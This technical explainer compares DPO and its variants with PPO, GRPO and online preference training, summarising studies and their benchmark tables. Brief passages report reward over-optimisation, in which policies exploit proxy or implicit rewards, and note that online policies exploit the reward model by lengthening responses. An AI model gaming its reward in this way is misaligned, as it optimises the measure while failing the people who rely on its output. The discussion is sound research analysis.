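DPO can fail here even when $\beta$ is small, because the gaps between log-ratios are exactly proportional to $t$ in this policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the unequal counts, DPO sets $t$ to 4 and gives the second-best response a probability of 98%. The example shows what can happen with one parameter, but not how far a network with billions of parameters is from expressing human preferences.

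### AuxDPO on language models

For a language model, AuxDPO needs two auxiliary variables per preference pair. With a small set of trainable parameters, such as a low-rank adapter, a developer can compute the matrix's null space and restrict $\delta$ to it. With full fine-tuning, the matrix is too large for this, so AuxDPO adds a penalty whenever the constraint fails within a batch.

This approximation matters because the gradients of a few responses in a space of 8 billion dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, which gives plain DPO. AuxDPO therefore includes a term that keeps the variables away from zero. It also caps their size. The result is an adjustable offset for each pair, limited by a penalty. Raising a chosen response's offset lowers the loss, so the offsets can account for part of a label that the policy would otherwise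 have to fit. This could help by reducing overfitting, even without misspecification.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback or on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. In each MMLU-Pro training pair, the chosen response was the correct option and the rejected response was a wrong one. The table gives the accuracy of the model's own answers to MMLU-Pro questions.

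| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The untrained model scored 25.4%. AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO after training on UltraFeedback is surprisingly large, since general preference data contain little of the knowledge that MMLU-Pro tests. Better use of the answer format may explain some of the lead. The two methods also used the same training settings, which may favour one of them.

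A second test measured how often the model gave the correct or preferred response a higher score than the alternative. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. With Qwen3-0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 8% relative to the untrained model, while AuxDPO's rose by 18%.

If misspecification causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters are trainable. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by training only part of each network, and report a significant advantage for AuxDPO when they trained just the last layer or a small adapter within it. This result supports their explanation better than the overall scores do. AuxDPO adds few variables, but its gradients take memory. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with AuxDPO used about 82 gigabytes on most of the GPUs, compared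 with 29 for DPO.

### When the reward model is the weaker one

RLHF's reward model and policy can also be misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO by how well their policies score on the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
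|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can be better |

Their examples use three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and a uniform reference model. In the case that favours RLHF, the policy has the same form as before. Comparing A with C pushes $t$ up and comparing B with C pushes it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at the reference model for every $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO scores 0.67 on the objective. RLHF reaches 0.89 by putting nearly all the probability on one of the two good responses, which is the only way this policy can avoid C.

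In the case that favours DPO, the reward model is restricted instead, and must give C the average of A's and B's rewards. The best fit then gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference model and scores 0.67. DPO with an unrestricted policy splits nearly all the probability between A and B and scores 0.96.

When the reward model and the policy are both too weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO produce the same policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a more expressive reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO. The difference is only about 0.000005 on the objective, so the case shows that a more expressive reward model does not always give RLHF an advantage, but it does not identify a practical risk.

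Collecting new comparisons during training helps in some of these cases. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$ and $t$ limited to 2, offline DPO stops at a $t$ of about 0.76, where the mean reward is 15.8. Online DPO, which compares responses from the current policy, reaches the limit, where the mean reward is 21.0. As B becomes rarer, it appears in fewer comparisons and no longer keeps $t$ from increasing. But when A and B both have a reward of 12, online DPO stays at the reference model, even with a sampling scheme designed to approximate the RLHF objective.

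Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened and RLHF used the classifier itself as the reward. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was too. These runs used online DPO, so they support the general pattern but do not test offline training.

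### Which model has the harder task

A reward model of the same size as the policy may still be less misspecified, because it has a simpler function to learn. It only has to predict the reward of a complete response, while DPO's policy has to match the soft Q-function at every token, and that function also depends on how the reference model would continue.

Shi and colleagues show how this affects the number of comparisons needed. They study two-token responses where the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's target depends on all $d$ because it mixes in the reference model's continuations. With $n$ comparisons, the mean squared error in reward gaps is at most of order $k\log d/n$ for the best sparse reward model, and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants.

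The sparse estimator behind this result has to search over subsets of features, which is impractical for large $d$. A practical alternative has a weaker bound, of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower bound holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and the practical estimator's bound is then larger than $d/n$. The theorem therefore does not prove that a practical reward model has an advantage over DPO.

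The experiments are more favourable to reward models. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either with DPO or as an ordinary reward model. As the data became scarcer, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, on both quality and safety judgements.

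## How offline training compares with reinforcement learning from human feedback

The theory in the last two sections gives RLHF some advantages over offline training, and DPO a few over RLHF, but it does not show how large they are in practice. Controlled experiments give a better idea. Most favour methods that generate new responses during training, although the gap between DPO and PPO on the same preference data can be less than one point.

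### Four differences between DPO and PPO

DPO and PPO differ in where the training responses come from, whether they use a separate reward model, whether they score fresh samples during training, and how they limit the KL divergence. Several common procedures combine these features in other ways.

| Procedure | Who wrote the responses | Separate reward model | Fresh samples during training | Limit on KL divergence |
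|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Other models or people | No | No | Implicit, on the stored pairs |
| DPO on data sampled once | The starting model | Optional, to label the pairs | No | Implicit, on the stored pairs |
| Iterative DPO | The policy from the previous round | Usually, or another judge | Between rounds | Implicit, on pairs from the latest round |
| Online DPO | The current policy | Usually, or another judge | At every step | Implicit, on the policy's own text |
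| PPO | The current policy | Yes | At every step | Explicit penalty on the policy's own text |

A reward model can label pairs for DPO without sampling during training, and DPO can train on fresh samples as PPO does. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a descendant of PPO that differs mainly in having no value model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses each response's reward minus the group's average as the advantage.

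The last column partly depends on the others. Even when the policy is close to the reference model, the squared penalty in DPO's loss matches a KL penalty only if the policy generated the pairs. Switching from stored pairs to pairs newly sampled from the policy therefore changes the regularisation, even if the loss and $\beta$ stay the same.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the experimental setup that most later work on over-optimisation follows. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model labels the training data in place of human judges. A second reward model, the proxy, is trained on these labels, and the policy is optimised against the proxy. The gold model then measures whether the policy has improved. Pushing the proxy score too far can lower the gold score, and the shape of the relationship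 between the two scores depends on whether the policy comes from reinforcement learning or from picking the best of several samples.

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but its implicit reward is also only an estimate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and all three methods over-optimised. According to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, quality fell once the KL divergence passed a certain point, most clearly in the smaller models, and a length penalty did not prevent this. IPO's bounded target did not prevent it either, so unlimited margins cannot be the only cause.

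### The same loss with fixed and fresh pairs

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training with the same loss, IPO's. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled the response pairs in four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. The offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter preference model, the same size as the policies, trained on the same pairs and then judged new responses from the policy.

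Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent at a given KL divergence from the starting model. They used one group of settings for the online runs, but pooled the offline results over several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths. Online training still did better at most KL divergences and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. Win rates eventually fell in both kinds of training.

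They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The stored responses are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
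| The preference model ranks responses more accurately | Compare each offline policy's ranking accuracy with the quality of its text | The preference model was more accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
| Losses that push rejected responses down are at fault | Imitate the better response in each pair instead | The gap remained, except on chatbot conversations |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

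The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Shuffling changes only the order, so the policy trains on some pairs long before it would generate similar responses and on others long after it has stopped generating them. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the data can be somewhat out of date.

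This result shows that a finite run with a small network can fail to use responses in its dataset. It does not refute the coverage theorems, which concern how well a method can do with enough data and an adequate policy class. Larger policies trained on the shuffled data came closer to online performance on two of three tasks, so limited capacity may explain some of the effect of ordering.

In offline training, the quality of the responses mattered less than how close they were to the starting model's output. Training worked better on pairs of one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy than on pairs from two later, stronger policies. A developer who can run only one round of sampling would therefore do better to sample from the model about to be trained.

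The experiment also helps explain why implicit reward accuracy is a poor guide to progress. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies, which wrote better text, ranked slightly fewer than half correctly. Online training keeps replacing the pairs, so the policy never learns to classify one fixed set. The chosen responses in the stored data became less probable in every run, with the largest drops in the offline runs.

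### PPO and DPO on the same labels

Tang and colleagues deliberately left out PPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the complete methods. They started from the supervised 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2 and trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The scores are averages over six benchmark categories.

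| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is small compared with the effect of the choice of dataset. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

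The average also combines gains and losses. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage on safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's fell only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models wrote out their reasoning far more often on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

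PPO can also use resources that DPO cannot. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, though the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. When the policy trained on prompts from GSM8K's own training set, its accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the supervised model. PPO needed no preference labels for these prompts, whereas DPO would have needed pairs of responses and a judge to compare them.

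The results were similar with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, while PPO averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to the set-up with the larger reward model cut PPO's average to 58.9, well below DPO's. The freedom to choose prompts can therefore also harm PPO's results.

A comparison by Xu and colleagues favoured PPO more strongly. According to Ivison and colleagues' summary, it found that DPO does poorly when the preference data differ from what the starting model would write, while PPO and a partly online version of DPO do better on such data and on safety and coding tasks generally. The success of partly online DPO suggests that the gap is due partly to the source of the responses, not just the algorithm. Xu and colleagues also used ground-truth rewards in some tests, so PPO was not affected by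 the errors of a learned reward model in those tests.

### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generates the training responses. In their offline runs they never copied them, so every response came from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In fully online DPO they copied them after every update, and they call the settings in between semi-online.

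The same judge labelled the pairs in every DPO run. For mathematics, the judge was a program that checked the final answer, and training compared a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and training used the best and the worst. Like PPO, the offline runs therefore already used responses from the model being trained and an external judge.

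Lanchantin and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, to evaluate how well models followed general instructions. The last two columns show results with GPT-4o as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
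| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. On mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly overall, with DPO ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard, so the freshness of the data mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

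The gap on general instructions may be unusually large because the runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes, and the offline policy learned from the starting model's answers to those prompts throughout. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of using fresh responses, since some online runs updated the reference model along with the generator. On mathematics, online DPO needed the reference model updates, because with a fixed reference model the responses could become very short and accuracy fell.

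Online training also gave the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model. Responses to general instructions grew longer, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint. Online DPO on general instructions alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both kinds of prompt together avoided this loss, scoring 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

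Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response did not help online or semi-online DPO on mathematics, probably because these runs showed little likelihood displacement, meaning that chosen responses lost little probability. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one to use all the samples also made no difference.

In a January 2026 comparison, Kim and colleagues tested their coverage theory's prediction that each round of on-policy data makes the next round more informative. On-policy DPO outperformed its off-policy counterpart and kept improving with each round. So did a related method that learns from differences in reward instead of binary preferences. Some existing methods got worse with more rounds, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on a single AI judge's judgments can cause overfitting.

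### Reweighting old pairs

Importance sampling, the correction that TIS-DPO applies to single tokens, also offers a cheaper way to imitate fresh data. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to whole responses by multiplying each pair's loss by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\ \epsilon\right).$$

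Without the cap $\epsilon$, the weighted loss on pairs from the reference model equals, on average, the loss on pairs from the current policy, if both models can produce the same responses. Near the reference model, the squared term in the loss then acts as a true KL penalty again. Nguyen and colleagues show in a calculation with four possible responses that the ordinary offline penalty can oppose the KL penalty when $\beta$ is small, while the weighted version still points in nearly the same direction. The cap is necessary because a product of hundreds of token ratios can become enormous.

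In practice, the correction works mainly by reducing the weight of some pairs to almost zero. In the worked example from the DPO section, the chosen response's log-ratio was −2 and the rejected one's was −10. DPO gave that pair a gradient weight of 0.31, but the importance weight multiplies it by $e^{-12}$, or about 0.000006. The average ratio fell throughout training in the experiments, so fewer and fewer pairs had any influence. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping.

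Importance weighting helped when regularisation was weak. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as the judge. At $\beta = 0.01$, most methods reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The importance-weighted version levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 and did not decline. Chi-squared preference optimisation also avoided the decline.

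Gains on general benchmarks were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 6.3% for the weighted model and 5.8% for DPO, a difference too small to mean much. The weight is also correct only if the reference model generated the pairs, which it did not for these public datasets. More fundamentally, reweighting adds no information about whether responses missing from the data are good, though it can stop a policy from drifting towards them.

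### When judging is easier than writing

The benefit of online training is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as offline DPO. The reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than those pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgement. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy, however little data there is, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum at each stage. The version with a reference model, which covers DPO, also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum.

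One proposed explanation for the gap in practice is that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, it is easier to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know which way to turn at every point. A network may therefore need fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward model than to learn an equally good policy, even if the two networks are the same size. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline training searches all policies.

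DPO treats the policy as a reward model, but the difficulty remains because the policy's log-ratios must still reflect everything that could follow each token. Finding the optimal policy for a reward requires solving the whole reinforcement learning problem, even though computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm.

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation with Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using DPO's loss and the same settings throughout. In each round of their online version, the policy generates 25 summaries for each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs selects the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. One round starting from the supervised model beat ordinary DPO with the same number of updates. A round starting from the finished DPO policy improved it further without new human labels.

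A round of this "online" training that starts from the supervised model uses data sampled once from that model, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. The two experiments therefore measure different steps. Swamy and colleagues compare training on other models' responses with training on the starting model's own, labelled by a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues show what continuously refreshing the data adds after that.

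Several findings support the simple-judge explanation. Ordinary reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, and chose better summaries from a set of samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't take a large network. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in an online round barely helped, so the benefit does not seem to come simply from more training pairs.

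### What would count against the explanation

The explanation predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, an online round raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of one human summary. A judge then has to know that human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. With this reward, an online round brought no gain.

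A large online gain in either test would have counted against the explanation. The lack of one supports the explanation less than it seems to, because other theories predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the dataset covers the possible responses better. A reward model that cannot learn ROUGE-L well would guide online training poorly under any theory.

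Another of their results, however, suggests that much of the advantage in the first comparison came from which model wrote the responses. They built a dataset in which the supervised model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. On these data, one online round from the supervised model did no better than ordinary DPO, so replacing GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's brought no benefit by itself. The online round helped only when it started from the DPO policy, which wrote new responses.

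The offline runs by Lanchantin and colleagues support the same conclusion, since they performed worse than the online runs despite using the same judge. An easy-to-learn reward model can explain that gap only if the policy also needs fresh samples to make use of the reward model.

If the reward model's advantage is that it needs fewer comparisons, the gap should close as the number of comparisons grows. In Swamy and colleagues' tests, the gap stayed at 10–12 points of win rate on every fraction of the dataset they tried. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That may be true, but a gap that persisted on much larger datasets would be hard to reconcile with their account.

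### Memory, sampling and tuning

PPO needs a reward model and a value model in addition to DPO's two networks. GRPO and online DPO don't need the value model, but they still need a judge and a way to generate text. The judge can be the largest part of the system. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the 70-billion-parameter reward model was more than five times the size of the policy being trained, and using it raised the average score by 0.6 points.

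Generation is usually the slower part of online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generating responses. Online DPO trains on only two responses per prompt, so its training step uses less memory than GRPO's, which trains on the whole group. However, online DPO may have to sample more than two responses to find a useful pair. If the sampled solutions to a problem are all correct or all wrong, they are wasted under either method, because DPO has no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

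Semi-online training reduces the time the policy spends waiting for responses. If the generator keeps the same parameters for ten policy updates, it can write the responses for all ten at once, in parallel with training. The time saved grows with the interval between generator updates, and matters most for large models, where generation takes a lot of compute.

Both approaches need tuning. Offline DPO depends heavily on $\beta$ and on when training stops, and the offline loss does not show when to stop. Online DPO sometimes diverged suddenly in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked for mathematics but was unstable for general instructions. On mathematics, the policy's next-token distribution became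 much less varied under every online and semi-online method, and adding a term to preserve variety did not reliably solve this.

An offline run is easier to repeat because the data stay the same and each experiment requires only training. A developer can label a dataset once and try many losses and values of $\beta$ on it. Online training has to generate new responses for every trial.

### Where developers use each method

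Offline DPO spread first among developers of open models. Besides Zephyr and Tülu 2, Ivison and colleagues name Mixtral-Instruct as a strong model trained with it. However, Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use online reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has since become the usual method for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, both learned through on-policy reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, and according to Lanchantin and colleagues it also used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks without checkable answers.

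Developers can also use both approaches in one pipeline. Tülu 3's developers used length-normalised DPO on preference pairs and online reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. The 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook makes the same division. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this division is not fixed. In their experiments, semi-online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics, while offline DPO fell furthest behind on the open-ended instructions that developers have generally used it for.
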